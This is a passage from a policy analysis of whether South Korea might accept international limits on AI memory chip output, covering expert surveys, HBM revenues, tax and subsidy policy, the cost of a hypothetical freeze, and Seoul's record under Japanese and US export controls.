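The Korean experts may therefore have been evenly split on gradual scaling and only slightly in favour of registration. They more clearly opposed a ban on capability jumps, though that question was optional, so fewer people may have answered it.

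The two groups also differed in makeup, which explains some of the gap between countries. The foreign respondents included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and academics who specialised in AI safety and regulation. Across all the practices, Koreans who developed AI averaged 0.83, while those who studied law and policy averaged 1.23, slightly above the foreign academics' 1.16. The developers' scepticism still matters for a forecast of Korean policy, because the government consults them closely and two of its leading AI officials, Bae and Ha, came from industry.

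The Korean experts were not especially worried about AGI at the time. When 정 asked them to choose the greatest of five threats to human survival, 49 chose climate change, 26 nuclear war and ten AGI. Nearly half thought AGI would bring more benefit than risk, and 28% thought the reverse.

The survey came before Mythos, the Korean safety law's first year and the debate over pacing, so its averages are poor estimates of what the same people would say now. Their ranking of the practices has probably changed less. Korean experts in 2024 preferred tests and precautions to limits on growth, and Bae took much the same position in 2026. But the survey questions were about what developers should do, not whether governments should agree on limits together or whether anyone should make fewer chips.

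### Chips in the debate

Two professors at Korea University disagreed on 14 September about how slower AI development would affect demand for memory chips, as 안, 최 and 서 report. Lee Seong-yeop thought weaker competition could reduce demand for data centres and GPUs, and then for HBM. Choi Byung-ho replied that research on keeping AI under human control also needs a great deal of computing, so Korean companies might even sell more. Both were considering a slowdown in which customers still choose how many chips to buy. An output limit would fix that number, so Choi's reassurance would no longer apply.

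Lee Seong-yeop also saw an opportunity for Korean developers to catch up if those ahead of them slowed down. Korea's interests could therefore conflict, because a slowdown abroad might help model developers such as Naver or Upstage but reduce orders for SK Hynix's memory chips.

In their reported remarks on these occasions, Lee, Bae and Ha did not discuss a limit on chip production, though they may have done so elsewhere, such as in the National Assembly or in trade talks. A refusal to answer would suggest reluctance if another government had publicly asked Korea to cap its memory output, but there is no sign in these exchanges that anyone asked them about it. An official who expected the question would also have good reason to keep quiet, because a public answer could unsettle investors in Samsung and SK Hynix and weaken Korea's position before negotiations began.

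## What Korea earns from AI memory and how the state supports production

Korean officials who avoid discussing output limits have a lot of export revenue to protect. In November 2026, Korea exported $62.98 billion of chips, 265% more than a year earlier. Chips made up 51.8% of all exports, according to trade ministry figures in 박's *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026). Their share had been about 28% a year before, by the calculation in Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026), and chips alone earned more in November 2026 than all Korean exports did in November 2025.

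Infobae's *Exportaciones surcoreanas logran 121.640 millones de dólares en noviembre debido a chips* (2026) reports that the ministry credits demand for HBM and data-centre storage, together with high prices. The figures don't separate HBM from other chips, or the effect of higher prices from that of larger volumes. The split between price and volume matters for the cost of an output limit, because a limit would hold down volume and could raise prices.

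### Profits, growth and taxes

SK Hynix and Samsung earn most of this money. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $63 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80% (SK Hynix, 2026). Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, 106.5 trillion of it from its chip division (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*). Its division for phones, televisions and appliances lost money.

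In September, the finance ministry used a market forecast that the two companies' combined operating profit would rise from 91 trillion won in 2025 to 638 trillion in 2026 (Xinhua, *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom*, 2026). The companies had made about 435 trillion by the end of September, so they would reach the forecast if the fourth quarter was slightly better than the third.

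With the boom, computers, electronics and optical goods, the category that includes chips, rose from an average of 7.5% of nominal GDP in 2022 to 2025 to 20.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'*. On 26 November the Bank of Korea forecast growth of 3.9% for 2026 and 4.1% for 2027, up from its February forecasts of 2.0% and 1.8%. The bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, acknowledged that households have not yet felt the full benefit in their spending, according to Lee (2026), in *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*.

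The bank also modelled a pessimistic scenario in which AI services are slow to make money, American data centres run into obstacles and memory prices fall. Growth would then be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.9 points lower in 2028. These figures come from HeadTopics' *한국은행, 내년 성장률 4.1% 상향 전망...반도체 호황과 AI 투자 견인*, a reposted news story that gets some of the forecast years wrong, so they may be wrong too. If they are right, even a fairly serious setback for AI hardware would leave Korea growing at more than 3% in 2027.

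The state gains directly from the boom through taxes. The finance ministry expects to collect a record 478.6 trillion won in 2026, including 136.4 trillion in corporate tax, according to The Korea Times' *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom* (2026). For 2027, it forecasts 216.7 trillion won in corporate tax, more than it expects from income tax, according to Park's *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026).

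Kim Byung-chul, a senior tax official at the ministry, said chip makers account for less than half of the corporate tax that companies file themselves (김, 2026, *추경 법인세 90% 벌써 걷혔다…반도체 호황에 연간 136.4조 전망*). The ministry puts this self-filed tax at 110.9 trillion won this year, so the chip makers' share is below about 55 trillion won, or 12% of all tax revenue. Their employees also pay income tax on large bonuses. The chip makers' own share will probably grow in 2027, since much of the tax on a year's profit arrives the year after.

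In July 2025 the market expected the two companies to earn 81 trillion won in 2026, about an eighth of the later forecast. Kim admitted that the ministry and the market had both been badly wrong. Overestimating profits would leave the budget short of revenue. The government plans to put windfall revenue into a Future Fund from 2027, and experts think more than 200 trillion won could be available for it. A reserve that large would make it easier for the government to absorb lost memory sales, provided it hasn't already promised the money to others.

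### How much of the boom is HBM

Counterpoint, a market research company, estimates that SK Hynix took 50% of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung took 33% (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Micron, an American company, had 18%. The shares add up to 101% because they are rounded (EconoTimes, 2026, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*).

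The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. It infers these figures from Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages its HBM. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two were nearly level in the second quarter, but Counterpoint shows a wide gap, so at least one of the estimates must be well off. Their combined sales matter more for Korea's national interest, and the two companies hold around four-fifths of the market on Counterpoint's figures. UBS, a Swiss bank, expects them to have about the same share in 2027, measured by storage capacity shipped.

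| Third quarter of 2026, trillion won | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 104.6 | 195.3 |
| Operating profit | 83.3 | 107.4 |
| Memory revenue | nearly all of its revenue | 140.7 |
| HBM revenue, Bernstein's estimate | 10.1 | 11.5 |

By these estimates, HBM brings in less than a tenth of either company's memory revenue. Most of the rest comes from storage chips and ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. HBM is also made from DRAM, stacked in layers. The two companies sold about $128 billion of DRAM of all kinds, including HBM, in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. HBM's $16.3 billion is about an eighth of that.

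A limit that affected only HBM would therefore hit a much smaller business than the export figures suggest. SK Hynix has also shown that it can switch capacity. According to TrendForce, it moved some production to ordinary DRAM this year when it had trouble getting customers to approve its newest HBM. The switch may not have cost it much. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that HBM prices in the second quarter were lower than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM prices soared.

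But the high price of ordinary memory is also largely due to AI. The servers that hold accelerators need their own DRAM and storage, so a cap on accelerators would also reduce orders for both. If memory makers all moved their HBM capacity to ordinary DRAM at once, ordinary DRAM prices would fall further. Phone and computer makers, including Samsung's own phone business, would benefit.

### New plants and the shortage

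SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, because the most advanced production is technically difficult and new plants take years to build. Samsung is more cautious and thinks the shortage could stretch into 2028, according to The Tribune's *Samsung Electronics posts record USD 80.19 billion operating profit* (2026). Both companies have a commercial reason to predict a shortage, since such predictions encourage customers to sign long contracts at high prices.

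SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, which cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that customers have reserved all of SK Hynix's HBM and DRAM capacity until 2029, but the company's own results statement supports only the smaller claim. Samsung has sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027 and wants long-term commitments for 60% to 70% of its capacity through 2030.

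The companies are expanding at several sites:

| Company | Site or programme | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, a plant in Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026, for more HBM |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, first phase | Full operation in 2027 |
| Samsung | All chip investment | 76.8 trillion won in 2026 |
| Samsung | Taylor, Texas | Equipment and cleanrooms now being set up |
| Samsung | Further plants in Korea and the United States | Under assessment |

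Samsung's Texas plant is for processors rather than memory, so most of the new memory capacity in these plans is in Korea. If Seoul accepted a limit, this would help inspectors but also concentrate the losses in Korea.

Each new plant makes a later agreement to limit production harder to reach. Before a company builds, a limit costs it the expected profit on the investment. Once the plant is standing, the company has spent the money and may have promised the output to customers. SK Hynix has kept some flexibility, since it intends to adjust the size and timing of its investment to demand. Negotiators who wanted to cap production at today's volume would be in a much better position before Yongin starts running.

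### What the state pays for

The government's plans depend on continued expansion. In June 2026 it announced "three megaprojects" for semiconductors, data centres and physical AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the world. Planned investment totals at least $947 billion, Infobae reports. It is unclear how much of this is public money, and such totals often include what companies would have spent anyway. Work has begun on at least one part, a data-centre complex worth up to $90 billion that the GS group started building in November.

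The state pays part of the cost of new chip plants through tax credits. In February 2025 the National Assembly raised the credit for large companies from 15% to 20%, so a company that spends 10 trillion won on a qualifying plant can take up to 2 trillion won off its tax bill. If an output limit then left some of that capacity unused, the government would have to explain to taxpayers why it had helped pay for it.

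The AI Action Plan for 2026–2028, which the Ministry of Science and ICT published with the National AI Strategy Committee in February 2026, contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries. Its overall aim is a "leap to the top three AI powers". Several of the targets concern hardware or very advanced AI:

| Target in the plan | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Obtain at least 50,000 advanced GPUs under state leadership | End of 2028 |
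| Obtain Korean-designed AI chips in stages | End of 2030 |
| Raise Korea's share of the world market for system chips, such as processors, from about 3% to at least 10% | 2030 |
| Set up a national superintelligence institute | End of 2026 |

The government originally planned to acquire 50,000 GPUs by 2030. The committee moved the target date up to 2028 but still considered the number too small for a top-three power. At the 390 million won budgeted for each Vera Rubin accelerator, 50,000 would cost 19.5 trillion won. The state's chip windfall is several times that amount, and the state has also been buying older, cheaper models.

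The superintelligence institute is hard to reconcile with a wish to restrain frontier AI. It would develop artificial general intelligence and other technologies that could decide which countries lead in AI, and it would have guaranteed independence and top researchers. The committee justified it by pointing to American projects that it thought Korea was too fragmented to match. It's unclear whether the ministry will meet the deadline. The committee's superintelligence task force has yet to name its priorities, but it inherits a plan to build the technology.

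The plan's summary and its chapter on computing infrastructure contain no ceiling on computing, GPU purchases or chip production. The nearest thing to a limit is that the climate ministry is to put the stability of the power grid first and apply its grid assessments differently by region, which could delay a data centre near Seoul. This is meant to draw data centres to other parts of the country, and the ministry is also to prepare power-related incentives for foreign investors.

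Under one recommendation, the science ministry was to survey the GPUs in Korea by mid-2026 and then decide how to allocate those the state had obtained. The count would be useful to anyone who later wanted to enforce a limit on AI chips, but the ministry wanted it because it thought Korea had too few GPUs.

Seoul's promotion of Korean-designed accelerators is another obstacle to an agreement limiting AI chips. If an agreement froze each country's production at its current level, Nvidia would keep an enormous share and Korean designers almost none. Seoul would lose the chance to build an industry it has begun to subsidise, as well as memory sales. It would probably ask for a quota for its own designers, as a country with a young industry usually would.

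### The cost of a one-year freeze

A rough calculation shows what a limit might cost. Suppose an agreement holds Korean HBM volume in 2027 at its 2026 level. Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter come to $16.3 billion, which gives a yearly rate of

4 × $16.3 billion = $65.2 billion, or about 86 trillion won.

The calculation also depends on how much growth the freeze would prevent. No reliable forecast of HBM volume for 2027 is available, so the growth rates below are assumptions. SK Hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026), but that figure covers one quarter and all kinds of DRAM. The calculation also assumes that prices would otherwise stay the same and that the companies can't use the spare capacity for anything else.

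| Assumed growth in HBM volume without a freeze | Sales forgone in 2027 | In won | Price rise that would restore the lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $13.0 billion | 17 trillion | 16% |
| 30% | $19.6 billion | 26 trillion | 24% |
| 50% | $32.6 billion | 43 trillion | 40% |

In the middle case, if HBM earned SK Hynix's overall margin of 80%, the two companies would lose about 21 trillion won of profit, around 3% of what the market expects them to earn in 2026. At a tax rate of roughly 25%, the treasury would lose about 5 trillion won, or 1% of its revenue this year. These are large sums, but Korea could bear them for a year in its present position.

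A longer freeze would cost much more, because each year's sales would fall further behind what they would have been. If sales would otherwise have grown 30% a year, the companies would forgo $45 billion in the second year and $78 billion in the third, for a total of about $143 billion over three years.

The limit could also reduce sales of DRAM other than HBM. If the two companies lost the same 30% of all their DRAM sales, at the third quarter's rate, the first-year loss would be about $154 billion. That is certainly too high for a limit on accelerators, since people would still buy phones and computers. A realistic figure lies between this and the lower estimate for HBM alone, and is probably closer to the HBM estimate if the companies can sell more ordinary DRAM at good prices.

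Higher prices from scarcity could offset part of the loss, as the last column of the table shows. The price rises needed to make up the loss are smaller, in percentage terms, than the drop in volume because a company also saves the cost of making the stacks it doesn't sell. SK Hynix says demand for HBM is twice what it can supply, so some buyers would presumably pay 24% more. Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027 even without a limit, according to the Taiwanese news site Anue. A freeze that bound every HBM maker could even leave Korean companies with more profit than they would have made without it.

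In the first year, however, contracts would limit the companies' gains from scarcity. Samsung has settled its prices for 2027, and TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in long-term agreements cover about half of all DRAM purchases. The companies could charge scarcity prices only on the remainder, and they might have to compensate customers whose orders they couldn't fill.

Korea's earnings would also depend on which product the agreement limits. If it capped HBM, memory would be scarce and its makers could charge more. If it capped accelerators instead, Nvidia could raise its prices, while three memory makers with idle plants would compete for fewer orders, so Korea would sell less memory at lower prices. If Korea ever negotiated seriously, it would have good reason to prefer a limit on HBM, although that would also bring inspectors into its own plants.

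### What the money can predict

Korea's economic interest in chips affects an observer's starting estimate of whether Seoul would accept an output limit, though it isn't a signal in the sense used earlier, because the government didn't choose it to express a view. Anyone who knew only that chips make up half of Korea's exports would rightly think Seoul unlikely to accept a limit, and would expect it to ask for a lot in return.

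The government chose to subsidise the industry and buy GPUs, but these choices are weak evidence of whether it would accept an international limit, because even a government open to one would have no reason to hold back its own industry if other countries did not do the same. The superintelligence institute is probably the most informative evidence, since a government worried about such systems could have subsidised memory plants without also planning to build superintelligence.

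Korea might still accept a freeze if it were compensated. The middle estimate for a one-year freeze is about $20 billion, which other governments could cover with money, guaranteed purchases or access to frontier models. Ha Jung-woo, the strategy committee's vice chairman, already sees memory as something to trade for computing power. A permanent freeze would be far harder to compensate, because the forgone sales would grow every year and nobody can forecast them well. Nobody could predict 2026 chip profits even a year in advance.

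The terms for China might matter to Korea as much as the compensation. CXMT, the leading Chinese DRAM maker, held 7% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, after its revenue grew more than eightfold in a year. Herald Business reports that CXMT is pursuing a second factory in Beijing that should bring its capacity to around 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. If an agreement left CXMT free to expand into HBM, Korean companies could permanently lose customers to it while they kept to their quotas. Even a Korean government that favoured limits on AI chips would have reason to reject such an agreement.

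## How Seoul has responded to chip restrictions set by others

There is no sign that another government has ever asked Korea to cap its chip production. But since 2019 Japan and the United States have restricted the materials Korean chip makers buy, the equipment they install in China and the memory they sell there, and Korean firms had money at stake each time.

A restriction on chips can limit destination (who may receive a product), technology (how advanced a product or factory may be) or volume (how much a company may make or ship). A chip output limit would restrict volume.

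### Japan's controls on chip materials, 2019

On 4 July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each export of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and photoresist to Korea (Baker McKenzie, 2019). Chip makers use hydrogen fluoride to clean and etch silicon, and photoresist to print circuits on it. On 2 August Japan also decided to remove Korea from its list of trusted export destinations, effective 28 August (EY, 2019).

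Korean firms had to wait while their Japanese suppliers applied for licences, and they couldn't be sure of getting the materials on time, but they didn't have to give up any sales or production. According to the industry association SEMI, Japan's trade ministry said the measure's purpose was "appropriate implementation of export control". Seoul saw it as economic retaliation for Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

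The Korean government fought back. Statements by Japan's trade ministry, METI, show that Seoul tightened its own controls on exports to Japan in September and that the two governments held consultations under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules in October. Seoul also gave notice that it would leave a military intelligence-sharing pact with Japan, but suspended that decision in November. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control body, argued in its *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* that Koreans had misread Japan's rules, which covered only materials above certain specifications and left one type of bulk licence available.

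Japan issued its first export permit on 8 August 2019. Its trade minister said he was announcing the decision only because Seoul was unfairly calling the measure an export ban, according to China Daily's *Japan allows 1st export of chemical to S Korea* (2019). Korean plants kept running, and the South Korean government paid for research to replace Japanese materials. The licensing requirement ended on 15 March 2023, according to *Japan*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures. By then, President Yoon was repairing relations with Tokyo.

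The dispute over the 2019 controls shows that Seoul will resist a chip restriction it considers hostile, even if doing so somewhat damages its security ties. The dispute is weak evidence of how Seoul would treat a limit that also bound Japan and the United States, because the controls singled out Korea.

### The October 2022 controls and the Korean plants in China

The United States began its broad restrictions on China's chip industry on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, reviews them in a later rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The 2022 rule covered advanced processors for AI and supercomputers, and the equipment needed to make advanced chips in China. The Bureau wanted to stop China from using this technology to modernise its military,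 design weapons and carry out mass surveillance.

The equipment controls affected Samsung's storage-chip plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi. SK Hynix was also taking over a storage-chip plant in Dalian from Intel for $9 billion. Memory plants regularly need new tools to replace old ones and to make newer generations of chip, so a plant that could not buy American equipment would gradually fall behind.

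Seoul asked for exemptions rather than taking this case to the WTO, and it already had a channel for such requests. In May 2022 Seoul and Washington had set up a supply chain dialogue with a working group on export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the US Department of Commerce. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S., Korea Pledge to Broaden Trade and Supply Chain Cooperation* reports that ministers discussed coordinating these controls around the time of Yoon's state visit in 2023.

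The Commerce Department first let the Korean plants receive equipment for a year. In October 2023 it made this exemption open-ended by expanding the plants' status as validated end-users (VEUs), which lets suppliers ship to approved facilities without a separate licence for each order. Seoul had accepted the controls on Chinese companies and obtained nearly complete relief for Korean ones.

Around the same time, Washington set a rule much closer to an output limit. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, a company that takes American subsidies for a chip plant must agree not to significantly expand its advanced production in China for ten years. The Commerce Department capped expansion at 5% of a plant's capacity. In May 2023 the Korean government asked the department to relax its definition of a significant expansion, but the final rule that September kept the 5% cap. Samsung and SK Hynix later took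 the subsidies anyway.

A plant that processes 100,000 silicon wafers a month could therefore add only 5,000. Korean companies agreed to this limit on volume, but they were free to decline the subsidy and to build as much as they liked in Korea. The limit also applies to wafers rather than memory, so if a newer process puts 20% more memory on each wafer, the plant can produce 20% more memory with no extra wafers. Negotiators who wanted to cap AI memory would need to limit the number of finished HBM stacks or their capacity.

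### The December 2024 rule on HBM

On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold to China. The restriction covers memory that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, which all HBM then in production exceeded, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. Companies had to comply from 31 December.

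The rule also applies to HBM made in Korean factories. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the United States claims authority over some goods produced entirely abroad if they are made with American technology or software, or with equipment based on it. Samsung and SK Hynix depend on such equipment, so they would have had to obey the rule even if Seoul had objected.

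Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix, which sold most of its HBM to American customers and couldn't make enough for them. Asia Business Daily cites reports that China took about 20% of Samsung's HBM exports, while DIGITIMES puts China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30% and notes that some estimates are lower. Even if HBM had made up a tenth of Samsung's memory revenue at the time, losing all its Chinese HBM sales would have cut that revenue by only 2% to 3%.

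The Korean trade ministry called the overall effect on Korean companies minor. It pointed out that the rule did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, and expected firms to reduce their losses by switching to permitted forms of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a licence exception for some HBM sales, which *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) describes. Seoul thus accepted a limit on where its most advanced memory could go, while looking for ways to keep selling it.

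The Bureau justified the rule partly by arguing that HBM supports advanced AI, which could make it easier for people without expert knowledge to develop weapons of mass destruction. Korea had recognised much the same risk six months earlier, in a statement signed by ministers in Seoul. The Korean ministry's reported response to the rule was about sales, as might be expected from an agency responsible for trade. But this was a rare case of a government linking Korea's main AI product to catastrophic risk, and the Korean government doesn't appear to have taken up the argument.

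Commercial interests also made it easier for Seoul to comply. Experts told The Korea Times (*US export ban on China-bound HBM likely to have mixed impact*, 2024) that the controls could help Korean firms in the long run by slowing the Chinese chip industry, though the firms would also lose potential customers.

Korean chip exports to China fell sharply in early 2025, and Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* reports that observers blamed the HBM rule. The ministry considered HBM sales to China small, so weaker demand or prices for ordinary memory probably also contributed. Sales to other countries made up for most of the fall, and Korea's total chip exports in February were only 3% lower than a year earlier. Korea could not offset a worldwide limit on volume by selling to other countries.

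The United States exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from parts of the December rules, but not Korea. The exemption concerns chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau, so inclusion would have helped Korea's toolmakers more clearly than its memory makers. Korean press coverage nonetheless linked the omission to the HBM controls. The Bureau also exempts some equipment exports from countries with equivalent controls, and DIGITIMES suggests that Korea could qualify by meeting American standards.

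By December 2024, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted exports by their own chip equipment makers, but South Korea had not. Seoul mostly left the restriction of Korean firms to American law. This may have suited the Korean government, which could tell Beijing that the restrictions were not its own. It also makes Korean compliance weaker evidence of what Seoul itself would choose.

### The loss of validated end-user status

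The open-ended exemption for the Chinese plants lasted a little over two years. *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) announced on 29 August 2025 that the department would close what it called a loophole. The legal text, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and the former Intel plant in Dalian from the list of validated end users, effective 31 December. The law allowed the Bureau to do this without prior notice or public comment.

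The Bureau expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, each taking just under 30 minutes, or 495 hours in total. That paperwork is trivial for companies of this size. The risk of refusal matters more, and the department said from the start that it did not intend to license equipment for expansion, according to The Korea Times' *US to make it harder for SK hynix, Samsung to make chips* (2025).

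Seoul's trade ministry said it had stressed to Washington how much the stable operation of these plants mattered to the world's chip supply, and that it would keep negotiating to limit the damage. The two sides compromised, and the United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, as Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports. The plants could keep operating, but the companies now had to negotiate again each year.

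The annual licences limit how much equipment and technology suppliers may ship, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a republished Reuters report. These limits go further than the subsidy condition because the companies didn't volunteer for them. American officials can hold the plants' production near its existing level by limiting their tools, although they don't set the number of chips the plants may make.

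SK Hynix has tried to use investment in the United States to win an exception to American export controls. Its American storage subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York State, and perhaps $100 billion over time. SK Hynix wants to help pay for them by making more storage chips at the Dalian plant, where it would install American tools in empty space. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. The commerce secretary appeared keen on the New York plants, but the official in charge of export controls still opposed any expansion or upgrade in China. By early November the department had neither approved nor formally refused the licence. The two sides were negotiating separately over Dalian's equipment for 2027.

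Chinese state media have tried to use the disagreement. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, James Jungbok Lee (2026) describes a Global Times commentary that urged Korean chip makers to resist American pressure because it harmed their commercial interests. Lee recognises Beijing's motive but thinks the criticism raises a fair question about American policy. His argument would apply more strongly to a limit on output, since China could present such a limit as an American attempt to hold back Korea as well.

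### Pax Silica and the November 2026 rule

While negotiating over its plants, Korea also joined a US-led effort to build a "trusted" supply chain for AI and critical minerals. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025 with six other countries, including Japan, Britain and the United States, The Korea Times reports. The declaration includes criticism of overcapacity and dumping, which many readers took as a reference to China, according to Digital Watch's *Nations unite to strengthen AI and chip networks*.

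The overcapacity clause gives little support to a cap on HBM. Overcapacity means that an industry can produce more than its market will buy at a profitable price, whereas AI memory is in short supply. A government that complains about overcapacity does accept that another country can make too much of something, but its objection is to subsidised competition.

A supporter of the initiative quoted in Asia Times says it commits members to a process for aligning their export controls and screening foreign investment. If Korea follows through, it might adopt its own controls instead of relying on American law. That would be a more deliberate choice, but the controls would still be about which technology can go to which destinations.

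The group has since concentrated on growth, and by June 2026 it had 24 members. The Korea Herald's *Korea joins AI supply chain talks at Pax Silica summit in Washington* reports that at the group's second summit, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jin-ah presented Korea's plans for a stronger chip industry, and the members agreed to prioritise energy, minerals, skilled workers and policies that favour innovation. In November, Korea and the United States were exploring joint data-centre and chip projects in other countries. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul eyes third-country AI, chip projects through Pax Silica* reports that Seoul said little in public because it feared a Chinese backlash. The group was set up to increase chip production, so its members are unlikely to use it to agree on limits, but it includes several other countries whose cooperation an output limit would need.

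Washington's newest restriction affects Korea mainly through contract manufacturing. The November 2026 rule, which requires licences for chips bound for five more countries, also tightens checks on the factories that make and package processors. Before the rule, officials presumed that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip, but a manufacturer could avoid the licence by verifying that it was not, or by having an approved packaging company confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, according to 이 in the trade newspaper ETNews.

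The new rule closes both routes for chip designers based in China, Russia, certain other countries and the five added ones, four of which are in Southeast Asia. It also covers designers whose parent companies are based in any of these countries. The Bureau wants to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies to order chips split into pieces below the transistor limit. Korean factories may lose some orders from small designers in Southeast Asia, who will need American approval first.

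The rule's separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies doesn't cover HBM sold as a component, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so Seoul still has a formal way to ask for changes. The rule also repeals a January 2025 regulation, never enforced, that would have capped most countries' imports of AI chips but exempted Korea and some other allies.

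### What Korea has accepted

| Measure | Destination | Technology | Volume | Korean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's licences, 2019 | Korea | Three chip materials | No limit | Seoul disputed them and tightened its own controls |
| US controls, October 2022 | China | Advanced processors and chipmaking tools | No limit | Seoul obtained exemptions for Korean plants |
| US subsidy terms, 2023 | China | Advanced chips | 5% more capacity over ten years | Seoul asked for more; firms took the subsidies |
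| US HBM rule, December 2024 | China | HBM above a set performance | No limit | Firms had to comply; Seoul looked for permitted sales |
| End of VEU status, 2025 | Korean plants in China | US tools | Annual limits on equipment | Seoul sought continued operation; firms took annual licences |
| US rule, November 2026 | China and five other countries | Advanced processors | No limit on production | Comment period still open |

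South Korea has accepted limits on where its firms may sell chips when American law gave them little choice. It has tolerated limits on the technology that may go to China, with exemptions that kept its firms' plants there supplied. It has accepted limits on production volume only at plants in China, in return for subsidies or for licences to keep those plants running. None of these measures limits the number of chips that Samsung and SK Hynix may make in Korea.

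### The companies' own production cuts

Korean firms have reduced output at home without any treaty. As memory prices collapsed in 2022, SK Hynix announced in October that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half and make fewer low-margin products. Samsung waited until April 2023, when it forecast a quarterly operating profit of 600 billion won, 96% less than a year earlier, and said it would cut memory production to a "meaningful level". In 2023, SK Hynix lost about 7.7 trillion won and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion.

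A memory company can produce less without closing its plants by starting fewer wafers. Shipments fall some months later, because each wafer takes that long to process. Inspectors could use records of wafer starts and finished products to check compliance with a limit.

The companies cut output in 2023 because customers didn't want the chips at a profitable price. They mostly cut older, less profitable products while HBM sales were growing, and raised production again when prices recovered. Under a treaty limit, they would have to turn away customers willing to pay several times the cost of a chip, prove to foreign inspectors that they were doing so, and continue for as long as governments required. The 2023 cuts show that a reduction is technically possible, but they are almost no evidence of whether companies would accept one during a boom.

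Competition law also treats independent cuts in output differently from joint ones. A company may reduce its own output even if it expects its rivals to follow, but competitors that agree to reduce output together form a cartel. Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act prohibits such agreements, as do American and European law.

Samsung and SK Hynix know the legal risk of coordinating prices or supply. In 2005, Samsung agreed to pay $300 million and SK Hynix, then called Hynix, agreed to pay $185 million in the United States for fixing DRAM prices. Buyers later accused both companies and Micron of jointly holding back supply in 2016 and 2017. A US court dismissed the case because the companies' similar behaviour did not show that they had agreed on it, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

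Memory makers couldn't copy the voluntary promises that AI developers made in Seoul. If the three HBM makers jointly pledged to hold production at its current level, competition authorities could treat the pledge as a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. Governments, including South Korea's, would have to order the limit. Korean law exempts conduct that another statute properly requires, but the United States and the European Union might still object unless they had joined or approved the agreement. Korean firms would therefore probably need legal protection in their main markets too.

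### Compliance or bargaining

One reading of this record is that Seoul complies when Washington insists. The HBM rule fits this reading best, since the Korean government did not openly challenge the rule and told companies how to work within it. The end of VEU status fits in part, because Korea accepted the new licensing system even though Washington had withdrawn an exemption it had granted only about two years earlier.

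Another reading is that Seoul bargains to protect chip production. The exemptions of 2022 and 2023 fit this reading very well, as do the request for a looser subsidy condition and the search for HBM sales that the rules would permit. The negotiations after August 2025 also fit, though Korea got less than it wanted. The dispute with Japan shows the same concern for production, but Seoul was much more willing to confront Tokyo than Washington.

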